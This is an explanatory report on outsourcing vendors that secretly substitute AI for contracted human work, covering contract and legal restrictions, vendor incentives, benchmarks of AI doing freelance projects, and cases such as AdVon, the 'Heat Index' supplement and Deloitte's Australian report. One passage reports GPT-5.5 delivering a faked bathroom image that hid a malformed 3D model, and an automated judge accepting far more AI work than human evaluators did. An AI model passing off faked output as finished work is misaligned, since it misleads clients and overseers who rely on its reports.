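# Enforcing AI-use restrictions when outsourcing vendors secretly substitute AI

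## What does it mean to pass AI work off as human through an outsourcing vendor?

AI substitution occurs when a vendor uses artificial intelligence without telling the buyer, on work that it sold as human or for which it had to disclose any AI use. It is a particular problem in outsourcing, where companies and public bodies pay outside firms for services such as translation, transcription or claims handling, and often never deal directly with the firm whose staff do the work. Laws, contracts and professional rules increasingly restrict AI in such work. These restrictions apply to how the work is done, which the finished product may not reveal, so it is unclear whether anyone can enforce them against a vendor that doesn't disclose its AI use.

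Real cases of hidden AI use have come to light, but this example is invented. An American health insurer, the buyer, wants short summaries of its customers' claim files. It signs with an American outsourcing company under a contract that requires a person to read each file and write the summary. The outsourcing company is an intermediary that has no staff for the job, so it passes the work to a vendor abroad, which employs people to read the files and write the summaries. One month the vendor's manager tells them to stop reading, paste each file into a chatbot and copy out the answer. The summaries arrive on time, the vendor bills the intermediary for human summaries, and the intermediary bills the insurer for the same thing. The vendor has lied to the intermediary, which may have passed the lie on to the insurer without knowing it.

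A worker paid by the piece can also make the substitution, by using a chatbot at home without telling the manager. The vendor may then believe that the work it bills as human was done by a person.

People call this laundering, by analogy with money laundering, which moves cash through a series of transactions to hide its source. Here the work moves through a series of firms, and each one sells it as human work to a customer who has some reason to believe the claim. The analogy is loose because laundered money comes from a crime, whereas a chatbot's summary may be lawful and accurate. The wrong is in falsely presenting the work as human, or in breaking a rule that the buyer or the state had set.

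### What counts as a breach

Three kinds of restriction are in use, and the same conduct can break one and satisfy another.

A disclosure rule allows a vendor to use AI but requires it to say so. The vendor abroad would have complied with such a rule if it had marked each summary as AI-generated. A vendor breaks the rule by using AI without disclosing it or by making a false statement about its use. Whoever enforces the rule has to show that the vendor used AI, but the paperwork usually makes clear that the vendor didn't disclose it.

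A sector ban forbids any use of AI for a given kind of work, and disclosing it afterwards does not undo the breach. Disputes then tend to be about which tools the ban covers. Nearly everyone would break a ban that included spelling checkers, but if "minor tools" are exempt, vendors have a reason to describe their own tools as minor.

Under a human-labour requirement, such as the one in the insurer's contract, a person must do, decide or review the work. A vendor can violate this requirement without using AI, for instance if a reviewer approves summaries without reading them. A vendor can also use AI heavily and still comply, if the rule requires only human review and someone actually does it. Violations are hard to prove because the enforcer must show that a person did not do something, such as read a file.

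How much AI the vendor used also matters. In full substitution, the AI produces the work and a person at most forwards it. In partial assistance, a person does the work and uses AI for parts of it, such as finding the meaning of a medical abbreviation. The AI draft with human edit falls between these, with the AI writing the whole summary and a person correcting it.

| Undisclosed use of AI | Disclosure rule | Sector ban | Human-labour requirement |
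|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitution | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| AI draft, human edit | Breach, unless the rule exempts edited text | Breach | Breach if a person must write; none if a person must only review and truly does |
| Partial assistance | Depends on the rule's threshold | Breach, unless the ban exempts minor tools | Usually no breach |

AI drafts that a person has edited are hard to classify. An editor might change three words of a summary or rewrite half of it, and a rule that requires "human review" may not specify how much of the text the reviewer must read. Editing also gives a vendor under suspicion a convenient defense, because a manager who cannot deny that a chatbot wrote the summaries can still claim that somebody checked them.

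### Why the buyer cannot tell

Economists distinguish goods by when the buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it. The buyer of a credence good cannot check its quality or origin even after delivery, and has to take the seller's word. Car repairs are a common example, since few drivers know whether the part needed replacing. Free-range eggs are a closer parallel to AI work passed off as human, because the customer cannot tell from the egg how the hen lived.

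Human authorship is a credence quality in the same way. The insurer can check the accuracy of fifty summaries against the files, but it still won't know who wrote them.

Even the quality of work can be harder to inspect than it looks. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a commission for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that it had faked with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture should have been based on was untextured and malformed, but a client would have had to open the 3D file to find out. Handing the inspection to another AI doesn't help much. The Center built an automated judge, tuned it on older models, and then had it grade newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A buyer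 that automates its acceptance checks could therefore accept a good deal of work that a careful person would reject.

Extra tiers of subcontracting make all this worse. A buyer that deals directly with a vendor can visit the office, ask for drafts or talk to the staff. With an intermediary in between, the buyer's contract normally gives it rights against the intermediary alone, and the intermediary mostly knows only what the vendor has told it. If both firms sign a statement that people did the work, the intermediary's signature adds little unless it has checked for itself. It has little reason to check, because its margin is the same whoever does the work, and awkward questions could drive away a cheap supplier. Each firm in the chain also keeps a share of the buyer's money, which leaves less for the vendor at the end to pay its workers.

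The reverse fraud, selling human work as AI, is possible for the same reason: outsiders can't easily see how the work is done. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that the app completed online purchases by itself. Prosecutors allege that its automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders. They also allege that Saniger gave false answers when investors asked about automation, and restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the true rate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies that hire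 AI start-ups to demand a warranty that they really use AI rather than people. A buyer of human work needs the opposite warranty, that the vendor uses people rather than AI, and has the same trouble checking it.

### What the vendor gains

Suppose the vendor delivers 10,000 summaries a month at $5 each, for $50,000 in revenue. Human work costs it $4 a summary, or $40,000, which leaves a margin of $10,000. If AI does the work for 20 cents a summary, the cost falls to $2,000 and the margin rises to $48,000. The vendor gains $38,000 a month by secretly switching to AI, and a penalty will deter it only if the expected cost of getting caught is larger.

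Twenty cents is a reasonable guess for short documents. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on public sale (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. At those prices, 20 cents covers about 7,500 words of input and 2,200 words of output. That is more output than a short summary needs, though the model's intermediate reasoning also counts as output. Weaker models cost less.

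The vendor can also use AI for only part of the work. If AI writes half the summaries and people write the rest, the vendor makes $29,000. If AI drafts every summary and the vendor pays $1 each for a quick human edit, it makes $38,000, which is most of the available gain, and it can truthfully say that people work on every document.

The price may not stay at $5. If the intermediary invites new bids, a vendor that secretly uses AI could offer $3 and still make $28,000 a month, while an honest rival that matched the offer would lose $10,000. An honest vendor can hold out only if customers will pay extra for a good reputation, and some evidence suggests that this has become harder. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork from January 2021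 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. The posted hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. These results concern whom clients hired, not how the freelancers did the work, and they cover individuals rather than outsourcing firms. But if buyers of outsourced work behave similarly, they are rewarding the low bids that hidden AI makes possible.

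### How much paid work AI can now do

These margins depend on the buyer accepting what the AI produces. Until recently, that was unlikely for most remote work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tracks the change by testing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, on 240 real freelance projects. Most were past jobs obtained from freelancers on Upwork, and the fields ranged from architecture to data analysis. Each project came with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compared the AI's version with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best of six agents passed on 2.5% of projects.

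By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, which the Center for AI Safety reported for Claude Fable 5. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, compared with roughly 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise to 15.8% probably came from the Center giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. A vendor can provide the same set-up, so scores obtained with it are the relevant ones for AI substitution.

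The saving is much less certain on large projects than on claim summaries. The Center capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. If a vendor spent the full cap every time and could not tell in advance which projects would succeed, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, more than the $633 average for projects done by a person. At a 41.3% success rate, each would cost about $363, which is below that average but still above the $200 median. These are upper estimates, because many runs would cost less than the cap. The temptation to substitute AI therefore seems strongest in short, uniform work, and it seems to be spreading to other kinds of work.

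*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in the index are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that need teamwork or contact with the client. These limits are serious for employment forecasts but matter less here, because a company that sends work through two other firms to strangers abroad has usually had to make it well-defined and self-contained first. The few successes in 2025 also included report writing and data retrieval, which are close to what the insurer is buying.

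AI still fails often enough to matter to a vendor. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A vendor that replaced its whole staff would risk complaints about quality, which bring scrutiny. It would do better to keep a few people to catch the worst errors, so that the client receives AI drafts with light human edits. This costs a little more than full substitution, but under many rules it is much harder to call a breach.

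## How often do vendors secretly use AI, and how is it discovered?

Hidden AI use by a vendor usually becomes public because something went wrong with the work. In three well-documented cases, someone outside the contract raised the alarm, and in two of them the clue was a book that did not exist. These cases are good evidence of how buyers find out, but they are of little use for estimating how often vendors substitute AI. The closest thing to a measurement of that comes from American newspapers and from researchers who hire people online.

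### Sports Illustrated and AdVon Commerce, 2023

The Arena Group, which ran Sports Illustrated in 2023, licensed product reviews for the magazine's website from AdVon Commerce. AdVon supplied many publishers and paid its writers, some of them in developing countries, a few cents a word.

In November 2023, the website Futurism reported that some of the reviewers did not seem to exist. It had found the portrait of one, "Drew Ortiz", on a site that sells AI-generated faces, according to *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* (Bauder, 2023). An unnamed person at Sports Illustrated also told Futurism that AI had helped create some of the content.

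Sports Illustrated said that AdVon had let writers use pen names, a practice the magazine did not condone, and it removed the articles and ended the partnership. But it denied that the articles were AI-generated, repeating AdVon's assurance that people had written and edited them.

The authors were fake, which AdVon's lawyers later did not dispute, but whether AI wrote the text remains in dispute. The following year, former AdVon workers told reporters that their job had changed from writing reviews to polishing drafts from an in-house AI system, for less money. Reporters also obtained a training video in which a manager opened a review by another of the fake Sports Illustrated authors, and the company's software listed the article's source as "AI". That review was for a different client, the magazine Yoga Journal, whose owner said it had not known of any AI use. AdVon said that it used AI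 only for publishers who wanted it, and that Sports Illustrated was not one of them.

To support the denial, AdVon's lawyers produced edit histories, which record how a document grew as its author typed. One showed the entire draft of a volleyball review, about 2,200 words, appearing within five minutes. The lawyers said that writers often draft in one program and paste the result into another. Many writers do, but pasting from a chatbot would leave the same trace. Reporters asked for the edit histories of the original drafts and got no answer.

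Yoga Journal's owner had already dropped AdVon in 2023 because the work was poor, but it didn't know how AdVon produced the articles. A buyer in that position changes suppliers, and if the vendor did use AI, nobody records the substitution.

### The Chicago Sun-Times summer supplement, 2025

In May 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer and the Chicago Sun-Times ran a summer guide titled "Heat Index". They had bought it from King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. King Features had bought it from Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago.

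The guide's reading list matched real novelists with novels they had never written, such as *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee. More than half of the titles were fake, according to Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. Buscaglia admitted using AI for research and not checking the results. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found that another article in the guide quoted a man as an official of Great Smoky Mountains National Park, though he had never worked there, and that a different article quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist who does not appear to exist.

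This broke at least two sets of rules. King Features said its strict policy against AI-made content covered freelancers, and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that the paper's editor called it a violation of the paper's own policies. The Sun-Times's parent company, Chicago Public Media, had only a draft AI policy at the time. If King Features' account is right, the freelancer made the substitution and the intermediary sold the result in good faith.

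The arrangement relied on good faith, with little checking. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that King Features had accepted his first draft without substantive changes; King Features did not respond to them. A Chicago Public Media executive said that nobody there had reviewed the section either. He told 404 Media, in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that the company had "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" at the syndicator. The Inquirer's newsroom had no part in editing its copy. At the Sun-Times, the circulation department had arranged the purchase to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, so the journalists who might have looked up a book title never handled the text. Buscaglia did his freelance work at night after a day job, and said he had seen rates as low as $15 for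 500 words.

Readers found the fake titles less than a week after publication, after people in the trade had missed them for about three months. Buscaglia assembled the guide in February, and The Inquirer published it on Thursday 15 May, followed by the Sun-Times on Sunday. On Monday evening a book blogger who posts as Tina TBR put a photograph of the list on Instagram and pointed out the fake titles. One of her followers reposted it early on Tuesday, and it spread. At 8.44 that morning an executive alerted the head of Chicago Public Media, who at first thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke.

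King Features dropped Buscaglia, and both newspapers deleted the guide from their digital editions. The Sun-Times now labels the source of licensed material and requires its own editors and a standards team to review it. That review should catch invented novels, but it would do little to catch a freelancer who asks a chatbot for a list of real ones, which would break King Features' policy just as clearly.

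### Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025

The Deloitte case is the best documented, because two Australian departments released their correspondence under freedom of information law. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. Part of the job was to check whether the system's code matched the law. The report cost A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

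Deloitte asked the department before using AI for the code, in a proposal that described the tools, risks and safeguards. After an internal assessment, the department agreed to a system based on ChatGPT, which ran on the department's own cloud account. Then, shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte described all this in a letter of 2 September 2025 that the Australian Department of Finance later released. The firm wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

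An academic who works on welfare noticed the errors and told a journalist at the Australian Financial Review. On 22 August the journalist asked the department about them, and the department asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a law journal article that nobody could find, and gave a real article the wrong title.

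Letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it was slow to learn what had caused the errors in Deloitte's work. Deloitte apologised at once, but confirmed to the department only that the errors were poorly transcribed citations and references. In its letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte attributed them to generative AI and said the employment department already knew this. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, wrote back on 8 September that Deloitte had never told her department, and asked the firm to correct the record.

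Rishniw also asked for the final instalment back, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. She argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had acknowledged its staff broke the firm's policy on telling clients about AI. She cited no contract term restricting AI. The Oberon Review reports that Deloitte made a partial refund. But if the tools had formatted every citation correctly, her first argument would not have applied, and the second would probably never have come up.

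Deloitte stood by its findings and delivered a corrected report on 26 September. In the methodology section, it now disclosed its use of AI for the code, which the department had agreed to. The list of changes in Deloitte's covering letter included no such disclosure for the citations, where the undisclosed use had occurred.

The Australian Department of Finance then introduced new templates for buying consultancy services. An agency that asks for quotes must now say whether it consents to AI use. If it does, the consultant must use only approved tools, check their output and keep detailed records of their use. If it doesn't, the template includes a reminder that the consultant may not use AI. The record-keeping duty applies only where the agency has consented, so these clauses give an agency that forbids AI no records to check the consultant's promise against. A separate government plan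 added model clauses that make contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

The Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns agencies that excluding AI could increase a project's delivery time and cost. A higher price for human work also increases what a vendor gains by secretly using AI.

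Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada with a 526-page health care report for Newfoundland and Labrador. The report cost nearly C$1.6 million, and a local news outlet found apparent AI errors in it about six months after its release (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations. The contract, signed in 2023, contained no terms on AI, according to CKOM, so Deloitte probably did not break any restriction the province had set.

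The province rewrote its contract templates ten days after the story broke. Suppliers must now declare any intended use of AI, and a minister said the government may audit it, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Canadian Accountant reports that the provincial accountancy body wrote in May 2026 that it could not investigate a complaint because the province had contracted with Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP. That case involved two legal entities of a single firm in one province, and a regulator has many more chances of having the wrong entity when the work passes through a chain of unrelated companies in several countries.

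### What is known about prevalence

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement, covering 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose makers were among the co-authors, flagged 9.1% of the articles, a little over half of those as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

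False alarms probably don't explain much of that figure, even if the detector can be wrong about a single text. The researchers tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely been released, and it flagged five.

The researchers then checked by hand 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. In 94% of cases, the publisher had disclosed nothing about AI. Most of this undisclosed use broke no published rule, because 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI and only two publicly banned it.

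The 9.1% figure also doesn't separate articles by a paper's own staff from articles it bought. The opinion pages of The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal are closer to a buyer's relationship with an outside supplier, since many of their writers are guests. The detector flagged 4.6% of these papers' opinion pieces in the summer of 2025, against 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers contributed only occasionally, and the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Like vendors, guests work where no editor can watch them, though guests such as senators and chief executives are hardly comparable to vendors paid by the piece.

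Hearst's newspapers had one of the lower rates in the audit, under 1%, only weeks after its syndicate had sold "Heat Index". One bad supplement is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can keep AI out of its own newsrooms and still buy AI-written work from a freelancer.

The other body of evidence comes from crowd work, in which researchers pay people small sums through online platforms to write short answers or label data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI-generated ones.

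This 44% is the share of researchers who noticed any AI use at all, and the share of answers that came from AI could be far lower or, if most of it went unnoticed, higher. Among researchers with more than five years' experience the figure was 60%. They may have run more studies, or they may be better at spotting it. Warnings and technical obstacles did not keep AI out: about 31 of the 44 had taken precautions, such as telling workers not to use it or disabling copy and paste. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had not asked them to refrain.)

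Of the 44 researchers, 28 detected AI use from the workers' writing style, 28 mentioned suspiciously fast answers, nine learned of it from the workers themselves, and only five used detection software. Speed is a useful clue on a platform that times every answer, but a company that buys from a vendor usually sees only the delivery date, which the vendor can choose.

Older estimates are in the same range. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers relied on AI for writing tasks, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used it for open-ended questions. Both predate the current models, so they are evidence of past rather than current use.

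None of these figures measures hidden AI use at translation agencies, data-annotation firms, essay-writing services or call centres, and it is unclear whether the rates there would be higher or lower. Firms have managers who can supervise staff, which crowd platforms mostly lack. But a manager can also order the whole staff to switch to AI, and gains much more from doing so than a worker who saves ten minutes. The crowd-work figures make it hard to believe that hidden AI use is rare among people who do piecework at home, but the rate for firms could be almost anything.

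### Why the known cases are an undercount

A substitution usually becomes public only if the output contains a visible flaw and someone who can recognise it sees the work, connects the flaw with AI and raises it publicly. "Heat Index" and the Deloitte report came to light because they were public documents with false references, and because a book blogger and a welfare scholar happened to read the pages containing them. AdVon's text might have escaped notice if the company had bought its portraits from a source that was harder to trace.

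In much outsourced work, mistakes don't reveal that the vendor used AI. Nobody outside the insurer and its contractors will read the claim summaries in the earlier example, and an insurer employee who finds a mistake will probably assume a tired clerk made it.

The newspaper audit suggests how much AI-generated text goes unnoticed even in print. Russell and colleagues checked 100 of the articles flagged as AI-generated and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 articles that the detector classed as human. If that share held for all of the roughly 9,800 flagged articles, newspapers published about 4,000 with such an error in three months. Only a tiny fraction of those can have caused as much trouble as the summer guide. The other 59% of flagged articles had no such error that could have alerted readers.

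Competent substitution therefore hardly appears in the record, and it should appear even less often as models improve. The assistant that Deloitte's staff used on the citations ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were far weaker than the models now on sale. A vendor can also use software to check that every cited book exists, which costs almost nothing and would have prevented both scandals of 2025. Models still fabricate things, as with the bathroom picture described earlier, but fabrications are becoming a less dependable clue, and careful vendors are the most likely to remove them.

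The public record could be misleading, because fewer scandals don't necessarily mean more compliance. As an invented example, suppose vendors secretly use AI on 1,000 jobs in one year, and 40% of the results contain an error that an outsider could recognise. Somebody might catch those 400 jobs. If secret use then triples to 3,000 jobs but the error rate drops to 5%, only 150 are catchable.

Some reported cases may not be vendor violations. Newfoundland and Labrador had a second scandal in 2025, when journalists found AI-generated errors in a plan for the province's schools. The two researchers hired to write the plan said the errors had probably entered inside the government, after they submitted their draft, and a government statement appeared to support them. A fake citation is good evidence that somebody used AI, but it does not identify who did. Other well-known cases, like the Canadian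 Deloitte report, may have broken no rule. Counting such cases as violations overstates the known total a little, but this seems unlikely to come close to offsetting the cases that nobody notices.

Workers are the only source in these cases who can reveal AI use even when the output has no visible flaws. Former AdVon staff gave far more detail about how the company made its reviews than any reader could have worked out from the text. But they spoke after reporters had started asking questions, and most did so anonymously. Workers also can't report a breach unless they know what the client was promised, and someone who writes for a vendor two or three contracts away from the client may never have been told.

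## Which rules restrict AI in outsourced work, and whom do they bind?

A vendor that lies about who did the work can face a contract claim or a fraud charge whether or not any law mentions AI. AI-specific rules add to this only in certain trades. Most of them protect members of the public who talk to an AI or are affected by its decisions, so they give little help to a company that unknowingly bought chatbot summaries. AI-specific rules also tend to bind domestic companies or licensed professionals, because the authorities can reach them.

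| Rule | What triggers it | Who is bound | Are subcontractors covered? | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (US) | AI used to communicate with a consumer | The business dealing with the consumer | Unclear for AI use | Federal Trade Commission penalties | Bill |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | AI that talks to people, deepfakes, some published text | Suppliers and professional users of AI | Yes, if they supply or use the AI themselves | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Applies since August 2026 |
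| AI therapy law (Illinois) | AI therapy, or certain uses of AI by a therapist | Anyone offering therapy in the state | Yes, if they provide the therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | Law since August 2025 |
| SB 1120 (California) | Software used to judge medical necessity | Health plans and insurers | Yes | State fines; wilful breach can be a crime | Law since January 2025 |
| 45 CFR 92.201 (US) | Machine translation of critical health text | Health bodies that receive federal money | Only through the body that hired them | Loss of federal funding | In effect since July 2024 |
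| Writers Guild agreement of 2023 (US) | AI in film and television writing | Studios that signed, and their writers | Only if they signed | Arbitration | Term ended May 2026 |
| Call-centre proposal, FCC 26-16 (US) | Customer calls handled abroad | Telephone, cable and satellite companies | Through the company that hired them | Federal Communications Commission fines | Proposal |

### Rules that require disclosure

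The clearest American disclosure rule is still a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced. A business that uses AI to communicate with a consumer would have to say so at the start of the call, email or chat, and immediately transfer the consumer to a person in the United States if asked. Each year, the business would also have to certify whether it had complied to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The bill seems to have made no progress, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

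The bill would bind any "business entity" that deliberately does business in the United States, which is broad enough to include some foreign call centres. But its wording on AI is narrower than its wording on location. A business must make "each of its employees or agents" disclose where they are, and that plausibly extends to a contractor's staff. The AI clause applies to a business that "uses" AI and doesn't mention agents. If an airline pays for human staff and its vendor secretly uses a voice bot, the airline could argue that it never used AI. A court might well reject that argument, since the vendor was acting for the airline. It is also unclear what the airline would have to disclose if a person read out replies written by AI.

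The bill's other half penalises companies for moving call centres abroad, but not for replacing them with AI in the United States. A large employer that sent at least 30% of a call centre's work overseas would have to notify the Labor Department 120 days ahead. It would then go on a public list for up to five years and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. None of this would apply if the employer closed the call centre and replaced it with software running in the United States, because the bill defines relocation as a transfer outside the country. A listed employer could also get off the list by amending its contract so that all employees doing the call-centre work are in the United States. On a literal reading, a contract under which no employees do the work would meet that condition.

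AnswerConnect, which sells answering services staffed by people, raises a related objection to proposals that combine AI disclosure with a right to a human. It argues that AI would remain the default, and that many callers wouldn't realise they can ask for a person or would hang up first. The company has a commercial interest in making this argument.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that supplies an AI system for talking to people must make sure they know that it is AI, unless this is obvious. Suppliers also have a separate duty to mark AI output so that software can recognise it. A company that uses AI in its work (a "deployer") must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty to disclose text does not apply if a person has reviewed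 it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. So even if a summer reading list counted as a matter of public interest, the publisher of a guide like "Heat Index" could have avoided disclosing AI use by having an editor review the text.

Article 50 does not generally require a vendor to tell its customer how it produced a private document. If the insurer in the earlier example were German, the vendor would still break its contract by sending AI-written claim summaries, but it would not breach Article 50, because the summaries go to the insurer's own staff and the public never sees them.

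The Act covers vendors outside the EU that deploy AI if the AI's output is used in the EU. Its preamble gives the example of a European company that contracts work out to a firm elsewhere, which then does the work with AI, though this example concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A European authority might still be unable to collect a fine from such a firm.

### Bans and requirements for a human

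Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in the state, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. They may also use it to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them, so even this ban depends partly on human review.

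Some online platforms hire therapists as contractors who answer clients by text message. A therapist who pastes a client's message into a chatbot and sends back the reply has probably broken the Illinois law, although the therapist might argue that the AI never interacted with the client "directly", the statute's word. The state can punish the therapist because it licenses them, wherever the platform has its offices, and losing the licence would end their livelihood. It has no such leverage over an unlicensed clerk who summarises claims for a vendor abroad.

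California's SB 1120 deals with contractors more thoroughly than the other rules here. Software may not deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. An insurer can't escape the rule by outsourcing the decision, because the law covers both health plans whose contractors use such software and the companies that plans hire to do the reviews. The law doesn't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law shields those plans from state insurance rules. Such plans cover most Americans who are insured through work.

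The law also protects only the final decision. Suppose a Californian insurer has a doctor decide every case, relying on a summary of the patient's file. If a vendor had a chatbot write that summary and sold it as human work, the insurer might believe in good faith that it was complying, even though the AI had chosen which parts of the history the doctor would see. Whether the doctor has then "considered" the history is debatable. A vendor that only summarises files could also argue, fairly plausibly, that it decides nothing.

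A federal health regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, similarly allows a hospital to use machine translation. But a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. The rule binds health providers, insurers and others that receive federal money. A translation agency usually receives none directly, so the hospital has to answer for what the agency does. If a consent form arrives in fluent Spanish, the hospital may be unable to tell whether it is an unreviewed machine translation, which would break the rule.

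The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, negotiated rules on AI in its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios. AI output could not count as literary material, so a studio could not credit a machine as a writer or use its text to reduce a writer's credit. A studio could not force writers to use AI, and it had to tell them if material it gave them was AI-generated. Writers needed the studio's consent to use AI. The agreement ran until 1 May 2026, and newer work depends on the terms that replaced it. The 2023 terms did not ban studios from using AI, and they did not bind a script company abroad that never signed. Union members work on the drafts and have a direct interest in reporting a breach, which gave the union an advantage over most regulators.

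### Would an AI agent count towards a cap on foreign staff?

Some rules that don't restrict AI could still change how much vendors use it. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and satellite companies in the United States, proposed rules to bring call-centre work back to the country. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) would require these companies to disclose when a call is being handled abroad and to transfer it to someone in the United States on request. It would also cap the percentage of calls they could send overseas, and the FCC asks whether 30% would be the right limit. The comment period ended in June, and there appears to be no final rule yet.

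The FCC's proposal describes the Senate bill's AI disclosure requirement in its background section but does not include such a requirement itself. It mentions AI mainly in questions to the industry, such as whether automated systems working alongside staff could save companies some of the cost of moving calls back to the United States.

The FCC's draft rule, published in the Federal Register (FCC, 2026), would cap the share of calls handled by "customer representatives located outside of the United States". The agency has not defined "customer representative", so it is unclear whether an AI agent would count towards the cap. The term ordinarily means a person. If it includes software, somebody has to decide where the software is located: where its server is, where the vendor has its office, or perhaps where the person supervising it sits.

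Suppose a telephone company handles a million calls a month, 600,000 with staff abroad and 400,000 with staff in the United States. To meet a 30% cap on foreign calls, it could move 300,000 calls to Americans. But if calls answered by AI count towards the total and not towards the foreign share, it could give those 300,000 calls to AI and comply without hiring anyone. If AI calls are left out of the calculation, the company has a stronger incentive to use AI. The cap would then apply only to calls answered by people, so with 400,000 answered in the United States, about 171,000 could stay abroad. The company would have to take about 429,000 calls away from its foreign staff, and it could give all of them to AI. Switching to AI would not help the company meet the cap if the AI itself counted as a representative abroad, but the company could probably avoid that by running the AI on an American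 server.

The cost comparison also suggests that the cap gives companies an incentive to use AI. The FCC cites average customer service salaries of $5,115 a year in the Philippines and $46,372 in the United States, the latter from official labour statistics. Without a cap, AI has to be cheaper than a Filipino worker to save the company money. For calls that the cap pushes out of the Philippines, it only has to be cheaper than an American worker, so it could cost about nine times as much and still save money. Salaries are only part of a call centre's costs, and the true ratio may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to remove the incentive.

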